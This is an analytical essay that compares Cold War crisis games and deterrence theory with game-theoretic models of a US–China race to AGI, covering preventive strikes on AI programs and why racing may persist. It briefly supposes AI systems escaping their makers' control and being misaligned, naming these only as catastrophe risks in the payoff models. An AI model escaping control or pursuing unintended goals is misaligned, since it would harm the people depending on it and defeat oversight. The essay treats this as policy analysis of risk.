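# Mutual Vulnerability and Restraint in Cold War Crisis Games and in the Race to AGI

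## Crisis games, assured retaliation and the idea of a decisive AI lead

During the Cold War, the United States government repeatedly had senior officials and military officers play out invented crises with the Soviet Union in exercises called political-military games, or crisis games. One team played the United States, another played the Soviet Union, and a control team decided the consequences of their moves. Players who had nuclear weapons rarely used them, which surprised some of the games' designers. The political scientist Reid Pauly later confirmed this reluctance in a study of game records.

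The obvious explanation for the players' caution is fear of retaliation. If each side can answer a nuclear attack with one of its own, a player who orders a strike should expect his own cities to be destroyed. But then the caution depends on both sides being able to retaliate, and that could change. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect that the first state to build a sufficiently advanced system will permanently dominate every rival, including those with nuclear weapons.

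Whether Cold War caution would survive belief in a decisive AI lead depends on three questions. The first is whether fear of retaliation caused the players' caution. If they held back mainly out of habit, temperament or moral revulsion, the AI argument is much weaker. The second is whether believing in a decisive lead would remove that fear. The third is whether an attack on a rival's AI program would then look reasonable to leaders who are neither reckless nor mad.

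### How a crisis game ran

In August 1961 East Germany closed the border through Berlin. On August 22 Paul Nitze, the assistant secretary of defense for international security affairs, invited officials from the White House, the State Department, the Defense Department and the CIA to play out the crisis in a game over a long weekend. His secret memorandum, *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation* (Nitze, 1961), gave the exercise a cover name, "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning", because a leak during the crisis could do real damage. The proposed players included McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. RAND, a research organization that worked for the Pentagon, was to prepare the game.

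The plan called for a Blue team playing the United States and a Red team playing the Soviet Union, with no more than four people on each. A written scenario would take the crisis to a point where some military step was imminent or already under way. Each team would then write a strategy setting out what it would do now, what it expected the other side to do, and how it would respond to each possibility. The control team would work out how the two strategies would interact, add the actions of other countries and some "acts of God", and give each team a different version of the new situation, since the two sides would have different intelligence. After four rounds over two days, each team would receive the other's papers. All three groups would then judge separately where the crisis was heading, and the weekend would close with a joint discussion.

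The Hoover Institution's *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961*, a catalogue entry for the surviving papers, dates the play to September 8–11 and confirms the four moves and the small teams. In Hoover's short film *Wargaming*, Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs its wargaming program, says the game ended close to the status quo, with some conventional fighting but no nuclear escalation, and that both sides thought they had won.

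Under Nitze's plan, the teams were to look for the best strategy consistent with each side's objectives, so the weekend game explored what the two governments could do rather than predicting what they would do. Averch and Lavin (1964) of RAND, in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, described three games about European crises set in the late 1960s, in which players could escalate all the way to general war. They concluded that such games predict poorly and are "doubtful sources, of themselves, of conclusions on crisis phenomena". Games do not reproduce the emotions of a real crisis or the way a bureaucracy can obstruct orders. Averch and Lavin valued the games for generating hypotheses that other methods could test.

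The control team is a further complication because it could push players toward using force. Nitze's game borrowed its format from an exercise that MIT had run with Harvard's cooperation in September 1960, about a revolt against a pro-Western government. Lincoln Bloomfield reported in *The Political Exercise* (Bloomfield, 1961) that both teams kept steering away from a military confrontation. The umpires wanted one because they had set out to study the use of force. Overnight, they moved the game's clock forward thirty days and showed each team a position so eroded that it had to consider sending in troops. The game ended in hostilities. One umpire maintained that they had accelerated the crisis rather than invented it, which may be fair, but the amount of violence in a game reflects the umpires' wishes as well as the players'.

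If players hold back even when the control team is pushing them toward war, a tame scenario can't explain their caution. A veteran of the early-1960s games, whose recollections were recorded by the Boston broadcaster WGBH, had expected it to be easy to bring players to the brink of nuclear war. But control teams fed both sides misinformation to provoke them, and it rarely worked. He attributed this partly to fear of a retaliation that might get out of hand, but also to a tradition that set nuclear weapons apart, another that American and Soviet soldiers must never shoot at each other, and the temperament of high officials, who could not bring themselves to be reckless even in a game and assumed the Soviets were much the same. We can't tell from one man's memory how much each cause contributed, but his account is reason enough to treat the role of retaliation as a hypothesis rather than assume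 it.

### Mutual vulnerability

Two rivals are mutually vulnerable when each can destroy the other's cities and neither can prevent it. The strategist Thomas Schelling, who helped devise the Berlin game, explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) why this was new. The order of events mattered more than the size of the explosions. A state had normally needed to defeat an enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's population. With nuclear weapons it could skip that step, so winning on the battlefield no longer protects the winner.

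The political scientist James Fearon builds on Schelling's point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. His example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy by comparison. Before 1945, a country like that would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now its nuclear forces make it very hard to invade. Fearon compares the old kind of conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger party tends to win, and the new kind to an auction in which each side bids by accepting risk. The side that cares more about the stakes may bid higher, even if it is losing on the ground.

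Assured retaliation, or a secure second-strike capability, is the near-certainty that a state struck first can still strike back with devastating force. This requires more than owning bombs, because some of them have to survive the attack and reach their targets. The opposite is exposure to a disarming first strike, which destroys or disables a state's nuclear forces before it can use them. Fearon applies this to AI, concluding that a new technology can end mutual vulnerability only if it makes possible either a successful disarming strike or a near-perfect defense against missiles and every other way of delivering a bomb. Officials were gaming something close to the defensive route as early as April and May 1967, when the Pentagon ran two senior-level games on new strategic weapons, BETA I and BETA II. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA II-67 and BETA I Game Report* notes their emphasis on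 anti-ballistic missile systems.

Mutual vulnerability developed in stages. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and it remained superior for a decade or more after that. During this period the Soviet Union could do terrible harm, especially to Western Europe, but it had far fewer ways to reach American cities than the United States had to reach Soviet ones. In the 1960s both countries put large numbers of missiles in hardened silos and submarines, the Americans several years before the Soviets, and neither could any longer expect to disarm the other.

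Official American estimates changed in the same way. The secret Net Evaluation Subcommittee studied how a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union would go. According to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), its early studies projected that the United States would prevail, but its final report described a "nuclear stalemate".

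These dates matter for the first of the three questions because the Berlin game falls in the middle period. In September 1961 the United States was still well ahead. Its players faced the prospect of horrifying damage, but it was not yet certain that each side would lose its cities. So if they were cautious anyway, assured retaliation in the strict sense can't be the whole cause. The chance of retaliation may have been enough to frighten them. If so, a partial technical edge would be less likely to let its holder escape deterrence, which would be fairly reassuring for everyone else.

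### What a "decisive" lead would have to be

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most important tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across most domains. A decisive advantage, often called a "decisive strategic advantage" in the literature, is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, including those with nuclear weapons.

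*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the expectation of a decisive AI lead the dominance doctrine. Its proponents expect AI systems to become good enough to do most AI research. Human experts would then no longer limit the pace, so progress would speed up and whoever got there first would pull away. The leader would use its systems for military purposes such as missile defense, drone swarms, and cyberattacks that might disable a rival's retaliatory forces. It could eventually neutralize its opponents with little loss to itself. The doctrine assumes that the leader can control its AI systems, which many other experts doubt.

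Calling an AI lead "decisive" combines three claims that need not all be true together. The first is that the lead is large. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote at length, thinks that in a rapid takeoff a head start of only months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The second is that the lead is permanent. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written about turning a temporary lead into a durable one. The third is that nuclear retaliation cannot deter the leader. Aschenbrenner writes that the military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

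A lead's size, its duration and its ability to defeat retaliation have little to do with one another. In 1945 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but its monopoly lasted just four years. The American economic lead over North Korea is practically permanent, yet it has not made an invasion safe. A lead could also defeat retaliation briefly, until the rival hides its missiles better. That may be the most dangerous case, because the leader would have to use its advantage or lose it.

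A permanent lead is hard to achieve. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path six months behind. If the path is steep, the gap in capability at any given moment may be enormous, but the rival still reaches each point six months after the leader did. For the lead to last, either the rival must run short of something, such as chips, electricity or money, or the leader must stop it. Amadori and colleagues describe how a state with a decisive advantage could shut down all other AI programs, by threats or by war. But it can do that to a nuclear power only if it no longer fears nuclear retaliation. A leader that takes this route must therefore defeat deterrence first, and the dominance doctrine depends mostly on its ability to do so.

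### Preventive and preemptive attack

A preventive attack uses force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is a standard example, because Iraq had no bomb and was not about to attack, but Israel expected to be worse off if it waited. A preemptive attack answers an assault that the attacker thinks is imminent. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, though historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack.

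The AI race mostly raises the prospect of preventive attacks. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, counts sabotage, cyberattacks and assassination as such attacks, as well as missile strikes. The targets could be data centers, chip factories, power supplies or the researchers themselves. He expects a state to be most tempted to attack when it sees its rival about to win, but a state that already had AGI might also attack to keep its advantage. In his account, leaders' beliefs about the technology matter more than what it can actually do.

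A bargain in which the leading state promises not to abuse its future power and the other holds its fire may fail because of what political scientists call a commitment problem. A rising state cannot bind itself not to exploit its future strength, so its rival may have no reason to trust the promise. American officials weighed similar reasoning when they debated preventive war against the Soviet Union early in the Cold War.

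A state that falls behind in AI and bombs its rival's data centers is attacking a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons that same day, which talk of AI "ending deterrence" tends to overlook. Believing that the rival will soon gain a decisive advantage makes waiting look worse, but it doesn't make the attack safer. The fear of retaliation would disappear only for the leader, and only once it had the advantage. One proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), tries to use the lagging state's position to create stability by having each state deter a bid for AI dominance with the threat of sabotage.

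For now, China would be the laggard. In September 2025 Mueller called the United States the global leader in frontier AI models, and that is still true in December 2026. The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while the best models with downloadable weights are Chinese and some months behind. Mueller doubts that Beijing must see this as an emergency. China's leaders might be content to follow closely, steal what they can and apply the technology better than the Americans do, in which case an attack would only interrupt the research they hoped to copy. But Aschenbrenner thought a lead of about this size could be decisive if AI began to improve itself quickly, and a Chinese leader who believed him would have less reason to be patient.

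## Formal models of when waiting is safe and when it is not

A government that fears a rival can strike or wait, and waiting makes sense only if it looks like the better gamble. In the late 1950s, strategists at RAND began to work out when two nuclear powers are better off waiting. Political scientists later extended the comparison to rising and declining states, and since 2024 a few researchers have applied it to the race for AGI. These models show which belief has to change before an attack that looked insane begins to look prudent. They can't show how frightened people behave, though experimenters have since tested some of these ideas on real players.

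### Secure forces and the reward for striking first

By 1958 both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and most Western commentators thought this alone made general war very unlikely. The RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter, in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), thought them complacent. His best example was the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, still only a madman would attack.

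Ten hydrogen bombs would do terrible damage only if they reached their targets. Wohlstetter imagined the ten bombers at ten separate bases, in shelters that could survive anywhere outside the bomb crater. He estimated that a bomber would still have only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack Rovere described. Any planes already in the air would have to get past an alert air defense. Given these odds, a sane Soviet planner might attack.

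Deterrence therefore depends on the ability to strike second, and Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get through the defenses, and destroy its targets despite shelters. A force that fails at any of them doesn't deter. Adding weapons may not help much. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a missile costing 16 million could destroy it on the ground. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker would destroy about ten dollars' worth of bombers for every dollar it spent.

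Wohlstetter warned that the Thor and Jupiter missiles the United States was about to station in Europe could provoke the war they were supposed to prevent. They would be close enough to the Soviet Union to hit it quickly but too exposed to survive a Soviet attack, and such missiles are useful mainly to the side that fires first. If both countries' forces were like that, he wrote, the standoff would resemble a gunfight in a Western, where each side's only reasonable hope of surviving is to shoot first.

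Wohlstetter called deterrence "a matter of comparative risks", and this is the part of his argument that matters most for AI. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. Its leaders might one day expect to lose fewer than that in a war they started by surprise. Waiting might come to look very dangerous if they were losing a smaller war, facing a revolt in Eastern Europe that threatened to spread, or expecting an American attack. Striking first would then be the smaller risk, so deterrence can fail even if the weapons don't change.

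Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), models the gunfight mathematically. The paper opens with a man who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the man is about to shoot, the man may think the burglar thinks so, and either may fire in self-defense.

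Schelling gave continued peace a value of 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack a value of 0. A side that attacks by surprise gets h, and the side it surprises gets −h. Let P be the chance that the rival attacks without good reason, through madness or a mistake. A side that waits gets 1 if the rival also waits and −h if the rival attacks, for an average of (1 − P) − Ph. A side that strikes gets h if the rival is waiting and 0 otherwise, for an average of (1 − P)h. Waiting is better whenever P < 1 − h.

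In his main example h is 0.5, so even a successful surprise attack is worth less than peace. If P is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and striking 0.4, so both sides can safely wait. If P is 0.8, waiting is worth −0.2 and striking 0.1, so each side attacks even though both would have preferred peace.

In this model, secure forces lower Q, Schelling's term for the chance that a surprise attack works. An attack that fails to achieve surprise leads to an ordinary war, worth 0. The condition for peace becomes P < 1 − Qh, which can hold even when h is above 1, meaning that victory is better than peace. If victory is worth twice as much as peace and surprise always works, both sides will attack however much they trust each other. If surprise works only one time in four, Qh is again 0.5 and they can wait as safely as in the original example, even though they value victory just as much.

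The same formula shows why belief in a decisive advantage is troubling. If winning were worth twenty times as much as peace, and losing were correspondingly bad, waiting would be safe only if the chance of a successful surprise stayed below 5 percent, even with a rival who never made mistakes.

Schelling concluded that a country can gain by making its own forces less capable of surprise attack, as long as its rival can see the change. It might even gain by improving the rival's alarm system. He compared the two countries to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the same vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

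The size of a force matters only because it affects how much of the force would survive an attack. Schelling argued elsewhere in the book that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual disarmament advice to limit missiles. Suppose each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. If both sides have 20 missiles and one side fires all of them, the other has about 10 left to retaliate with. If both have 200, about 100 are left. The larger arsenals are safer, provided that 100 missiles are enough to deter and 10 are not. But if every attacking missile destroyed its target, none would be left to retaliate with in either case, and the larger arsenals would be no safer.

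Schelling found that two calm players who both know the value of P don't fall into the spiral of suspicion he had set out to show, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. Either P is high enough to make one of them attack, or neither has anything further to fear. The spiral returns if fear makes players quicker to attack, or if they rely on imperfect warning systems. A radar crew determined never to miss an attack will raise more false alarms, which makes its country more dangerous to the rival and the rival's own crews jumpier. Secure forces help here too, because a country that can absorb an attack doesn't have to act on an ambiguous radar signal.

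### Rising powers and promises that don't bind

A country can have secure forces today and still expect to be helpless in five years. To explain why it might fight, political scientists start with the puzzle of why wars happen at all. Because war is destructive, some peaceful settlement should always leave both sides better off than fighting would.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, illustrated the puzzle with two states that dispute a territory worth 1. The state that wants more would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of the value. Fighting is therefore worth p(1 − d) to that state and (1 − p)(1 − d) to its rival. If p is 0.6 and d is 0.2, they can expect 0.48 and 0.32, a total of 0.80. If they didn't fight, they would have another 0.20 to share.

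In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gave three reasons why rational states might fight. They may misjudge each other because each has private information and a motive to bluff, they may be fighting over something they can't divide, or they may have a commitment problem, meaning they can't trust each other to keep an agreement. Powell argued that the second reason is also a commitment problem, because even when the prize can't be divided, there are agreements both sides would prefer to war if they could trust each other to keep them.

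Preventive war is the clearest case in which waiting is unsafe. Powell showed that if power shifts far enough and fast enough, the rising state is certain to want to break its promises, so the declining state fights before it weakens.

A simplified version of the argument gives an exact condition for war. In this version, the prize yields a benefit of 1 every year instead of once. The declining state would win a war today with probability p, and a war next year or later with the lower probability p′. Fighting destroys a fraction d of all future benefits. Patience is δ, a number between 0 and 1, and a benefit next year is worth δ times as much as the same benefit today.

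By fighting now, the declining state locks in an average of p(1 − d) a year, which over all future years is worth p(1 − d)/(1 − δ). If it waits, the best that the rising state can do is hand over the whole of this year's benefit, worth 1. From next year the rising state will concede only what it must to avoid a war, and that is worth p′(1 − d)/(1 − δ) at the time. The declining state attacks if

p(1 − d)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δp′(1 − d)/(1 − δ),

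which simplifies to

(1 − d)(p − δp′) > 1 − δ.

If δ is 0.9, d is 0.2 and p is 0.6, fighting now is worth 4.8 to the declining state. If its chance of winning will drop to 0.2 next year, waiting is worth at most 2.44, so it attacks. If the chance will drop only to 0.55, waiting can be worth 4.96, and the two states can strike a bargain. They can do the same each year as the chance keeps falling by 0.05. The declining state's chance may therefore fall from 0.6 to 0.2 over eight years without giving it a good reason to fight, yet it would fight to prevent the same fall in a single year. This is why forecasts of a sudden AI takeoff worry strategists more than forecasts of steady progress toward the same end.

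The condition also shows when nuclear weapons deter an attack. Suppose the declining state expects to have no chance of winning next year, so p′ is 0. With d at 0.2, it attacks. If war would destroy 90 percent of everything (d = 0.9), the left side of the simplified condition falls to 0.06, below the 0.1 on the right, and the state doesn't attack. But if δ rises to 0.99, meaning the government cares nearly as much about the distant future as about the present, the right side drops to 0.01 and the state attacks again. Such a government prefers a permanent share of a ruined world to one good year followed by nothing. This result requires a belief that domination would be permanent, rather than just worry about a bad decade.

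Powell's account also covers the gunfight. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain, a country that declines to strike first gives the advantage to its opponent, which may strike first instead. This is effectively a large and rapid shift in power that happens in the time it takes to launch.

Better information does not always prevent conflict. Powell's example is Britain in 1939. After years of uncertainty about how much Hitler wanted, the British went to war because they learned that no concession they were willing to make would satisfy him. Reliable intelligence about a rival's AI program may likewise reassure a state or confirm its worst fears.

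Powell also described a different route to war. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may decide that one attempt to remove the threat is cheaper than guarding against it forever. An AI race that takes a large share of national income with no end in sight could create the same temptation, even if power never shifted suddenly.

In principle, the two states could avoid the danger of a rapid shift in power by bargaining over the shift itself. The rising state could slow its AI program to a pace the other can accept, much as the eight small steps removed the reason for war. For this to work, the declining state must be able to verify that the program has slowed and detect any cheating early enough to respond.

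### When an attack on an AI program would look worthwhile

The comparison becomes clearer with a simple rule for a state that is behind in the race. The state attacks if

s·q·L > r·C + k.

Here q is the probability the state assigns to being dominated by its rival if it does not attack, L is how much it would lose if that happened, and s is the chance that an attack would prevent it. The chance that the rival retaliates with nuclear weapons is r, the damage from that retaliation is C, and k covers other losses, such as those from sanctions or reduced trade. A state that waits expects to lose qL. A state that attacks still expects to lose qL if the attack fails, and adds an expected loss of rC + k whether or not it succeeds. Under the rule, the expected loss that an attack avoids, sqL, has to exceed the rC + k that it adds.

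The numbers below are an illustration, and nobody has measured any of them. Nuclear retaliation costs 100 and the other costs come to 2.

| Loss if dominated (L) | Belief (q) | Chance of success (s) | Chance of retaliation (r) | Loss avoided (s·q·L) | Cost added (r·C + k) | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 14.4 | 32 | No |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 72 | 32 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 25 | 32 | No |
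| 100 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 72 | 102 | No |

A state in a serious but ordinary competition (L = 20) does not strike, even when it is 90 percent sure of losing. If it thinks domination would be as bad as a nuclear attack, it strikes, even though the rival's missiles are the same in both cases.

But the temptation to attack depends on confidence as well as fear. When q and s both drop to 0.5, the state holds back even though it fears domination as much as before. A government would have to be fairly sure both that the rival is about to win and that an attack would stop it, and it is hard to be sure of either about a secret program in another country. It is also easy to overestimate s, the chance that an attack prevents domination. Destroying the data centers may only postpone domination if the rival can rebuild within a year and still win.

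Certain retaliation deters even the most frightened state in the table. With r at 1, an attack would bring a loss of 102, which avoiding a loss of 100 can't justify even if success is certain. At the original values of q and s, L would have to exceed about 142 for an attack to be worthwhile, so the attacker would have to think domination considerably worse than devastation. Most governments would surely prefer domination to devastation, but a government might not if it expects domination to mean the extermination of its people, or if it confuses the end of its own rule with the end of the country.

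The "Yes" in the second row therefore depends on retaliation being doubtful. With L at 100 and the original confidence, the state attacks whenever it puts the chance of nuclear retaliation below 70 percent. Bombing data centers does not lower that chance, because it leaves the rival's nuclear forces intact. Fearon's 2025 essay, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, is about whether AI could eventually remove the threat of retaliation.

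The attacker's best hope is that the rival won't want to start a nuclear war over an attack on computers, and that hope isn't absurd. Suppose the state uses a cyberattack that it thinks has only a 1 percent chance of bringing nuclear retaliation. The added expected loss is then 3. Even with L at 20 and q and s at 0.5, the expected loss avoided is 5, so the state attacks. A state will therefore choose quiet sabotage at a much smaller avoided loss than it would need to choose bombing, and it can do so without apocalyptic beliefs.

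### Why the size of a catastrophe may not slow a race

Nuclear weapons made leaders careful because the possible loss was so large. AGI might have the same effect, since many researchers think it could cause a catastrophe if it escaped its makers' control. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes the common reply that an AI race involves no mutually assured destruction, because the loser can't build its own system once it has lost. The post disputes the conclusion that everyone must therefore race.

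Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, defends a pessimistic view of this kind with a formal model, which he first circulated in 2025 and revised in May 2026. Two players compete to deploy AGI. The first to do so is the leader and the other is the follower. AGI is worth V, and the leader pays an investment cost I. With probability π the system is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend, and the follower then gets a share S of the value. Otherwise there is a global catastrophe that costs each player D. The payoffs are:

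- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player wants to go first when leading has a higher payoff than following. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels and D does not affect the decision. The player therefore deploys once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π).

Tan compares this with a nuclear standoff, in which waiting preserves the status quo and is worth 0. There π stands for the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, V for the value of succeeding, and D for the cost of retaliation. A strike pays only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With I at 10, π at 0.5 and S at 0, the thresholds are:

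| Cost of catastrophe (D) | V needed for a nuclear first strike | V needed to deploy AGI first |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,020 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 10,020 | 20 |

In the formal models, making nuclear war ten times worse makes a first strike about ten times harder to justify, but the same increase in the severity of an AI catastrophe does not weaken the case for racing to AGI.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 and a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000. A player who deploys has an expected loss of 460. A player who waits has an expected loss of 500, because the rival deploys instead, the chance of catastrophe is still 50%, and the player who waits gets none of the prize. Both players therefore rush to deploy. Tan calls the range in which players deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 20 to 1,020, and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

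The two columns differ only in the value of waiting. If the AGI player had a safe option worth 0, its threshold would be 1,020, the same as the nuclear figure. Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys at once with the same odds of disaster. That may be fair for the last weeks of a close race, but it is a poor description of a race in which the rival is a year behind or might also wait if it saw the leader waiting. In Tan's equations, safety improves with research time, so a delay by both players would be worth a good deal, but neither payoff covers that case. Tan accepts that a leader who could verify that its rival was far behind would go back to weighing benefits and drawbacks normally, but he thinks that near the finish the same transparency could make a desperate laggard rush out an unsafe system.

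Fear of catastrophe can even speed up deployment. If each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the catastrophe term no longer cancels. Suppose a player gives itself a 50 percent chance of building aligned AGI and its rival only 40 percent, with D at 1,000 and S at 0. Its threshold falls to −180, so it would deploy an AGI worth nothing to keep the rival from deploying first. Tan therefore doubts that a serious accident would make either side more cautious. Both would be more afraid of a disaster, and each might decide to hurry as a result.

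Tan's players choose when to deploy AGI, and neither can bomb, sabotage or threaten the other. He also assumes that the winner dominates the loser in every domain, which rules out a credible second strike. That assumption is the point in dispute, so his model can't be evidence for it. Tan shows how much the assumption matters when he adds a financial penalty for unsafe deployment. Because only the leader pays the penalty, it doesn't cancel out, and a large enough one removes the suicide region. A nuclear threat against whoever deploys first would also add a penalty for the leader, although a nuclear war would harm the follower too.

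### Models in which restraint can last

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches a more hopeful result from similar assumptions. In its model, two countries each choose between a cautious pace and an accelerated one. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still has a chance x of arriving first, where x is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of misuse, loss of control or war.

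When both are cautious, each has an even chance of winning and can expect (A + B)/2. A country that breaks ranks raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and brings the cost c on itself as well as its rival. Restraint is stable if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

If the inequality is reversed, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had held back.

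Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, which makes cheating worth 16. If c is 10, both countries race. If c is 30, each country does best to stay cautious as long as the other does, because its expected payoff is 60 if it stays cautious and 46 if it cheats. The size of the danger therefore matters a great deal here, and Tan's conclusion seems to be reversed.

The two models are more similar than they look. Suppose c is 30 but the rival has already accelerated. The country now bears the cost whatever it does, and it gets 30 by racing and 14 by holding back. The danger cancels out of the comparison, as it does in Tan's equations. Abraham and colleagues allow for a moment when both countries are still cautious, and Tan's model starts later. Both could be right, in which case the practical question is whether the United States and China have already passed that moment. They are certainly both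 building quickly, but most of the danger in these models comes from systems that nobody has deployed yet, so the two countries may still be able to hold back.

The RAND model represents a decisive advantage through the gap between A and B. The researchers assume that B is positive, so the country in second place still gains something from AGI. If losing meant subjugation, B might be −100. Abandoning restraint would then be worth 40, and a shared danger of 30 would no longer be enough to prevent it. For restraint to hold, the countries would need to believe that the danger was larger or that the penalty for coming second was smaller.

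Abraham and colleagues also examine a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives. Countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress. If caution earns more than racing in the meantime, restraint can survive even when the final prize would tempt a country to cheat, so long as AGI seems far off. Suppose that in the case above where c is 10, cheating gains 6 if AGI arrives and loses 1 in interim returns if it doesn't. A country that cheats then loses on average if the chance of AGI in each round is 10 percent, but gains if it is 50 percent. An agreement made early could therefore break down as AGI gets close, when it matters most, which resembles Tan's fear of a sprint at the end. It is also far from clear that caution would earn more in the meantime, since companies that race have been winning the customers.

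Countries can support restraint by threatening to race permanently if the other side cheats, but the threat works only if they can detect cheating. They also have to agree about the danger. The RAND researchers assume that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, which they list as a limitation of the model. Suppose American officials put c at 30 and Chinese officials put it at 10, or the reverse. The less worried country races, and the more worried one, expecting this, speeds up too. Verification doesn't solve this problem, because seeing what a rival is building doesn't change how dangerous the rival thinks it is.

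Unlike either of these models, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) allows one country to attack the other's program. Root begins with a single round between the United States and China in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth, yet each country does best to sabotage the other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might supply, repeated rounds, and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repetition can help. The conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

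In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that advocates of racing misread their own assumptions. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and if states put survival first, an American race to build it would give rivals a powerful reason to go to war before it succeeded. They see the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it is confident that the other will too. This is the RAND model with a large c, part of which is the danger of being attacked. A rival's ability to hit back, which Tan leaves out, may therefore be one of the better reasons for a leading country not to race.

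## What held players back in Cold War crisis games

The formal models set out when a government ought to hold back. For the crisis games, there are also records of how players explained their decisions, which the organizers kept from the discussions after the last move.

Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used the records of 26 American games played between 1958 and 1972 to ask why officials so rarely chose to use nuclear weapons. Only some of the opponents in these games had nuclear weapons. Officials' arguments are much easier to obtain from games than from real crises. When the government declassifies a game, it tends to withhold real facts, such as what a weapon can do, but release the players' arguments, because the crisis was fictional.

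Jan Ludvik, a Prague scholar of deterrence who reviewed Pauly's study in *Article Review 120* (Ludvik, 2019), accepts that the games were realistic enough to learn from. He quotes the Pentagon official John McNaughton, who said during the Cuban missile crisis that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". Jacquelyn Schneider likewise says in the Hoover Institution's film that players in the 1961 Berlin game applied its lessons directly in the missile crisis. Participants often think well of an exercise they worked hard at, so such praise is limited evidence. Still, the players were the kind of people who advise presidents on nuclear weapons, and some later did.

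### The reasons players gave

Pauly tested five explanations for the players' restraint. Deterrence meant that they feared retaliation, and practicality that they saw no military need for nuclear weapons. Reputation covered the damage to their standing, ethics the wrongness of using such weapons, and precedent the danger of making later use easier. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald had earlier searched the records of real decisions for "taboo talk", and Pauly searched the games for "deterrence talk", "practicality talk" and so on. A single game could count under several headings. Ludvik reports these results:

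| Reason | Games in which players gave it | Games in which it was the only reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 12 | 5 |
| Practicality | 9 | 1 |
| Reputation | 8 | 0 |
| Ethics | 3 | 0 |
| Precedent | 1 | 0 |

(In another passage Ludvik puts ethics at two games, which makes no difference to what follows.)

Fear of retaliation was the most common reason for restraint, but players cited it in only 12 of the 26 games. It was the only reason they gave in five of those games, and in the other seven they gave at least one more.

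Ludvik's main objection is that the remaining reason might not have been enough. Pauly writes that the five reasons can work separately or together, which seems to imply that any one of them alone could stop a nuclear attack. The counts support that only for deterrence and, based on one game, for practicality. Players never gave reputation, ethics or precedent as their sole reason, so these may matter only when something else is already holding players back. For example, a general worried about both Soviet missiles and world opinion might stop worrying about world opinion once the missiles were gone.

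The counts also imply that Pauly could not identify any of the five reasons in at least seven of the 26 games. They add up to 33 mentions, six of which come from games with only one reason. The other 27 come from games with at least two reasons each, so there can be at most 13 such games, and at most 19 games with any reason at all. In some of the remaining games, the record may be poor or ambiguous. In others, the players may never have considered nuclear weapons seriously enough to need a reason for rejecting them.

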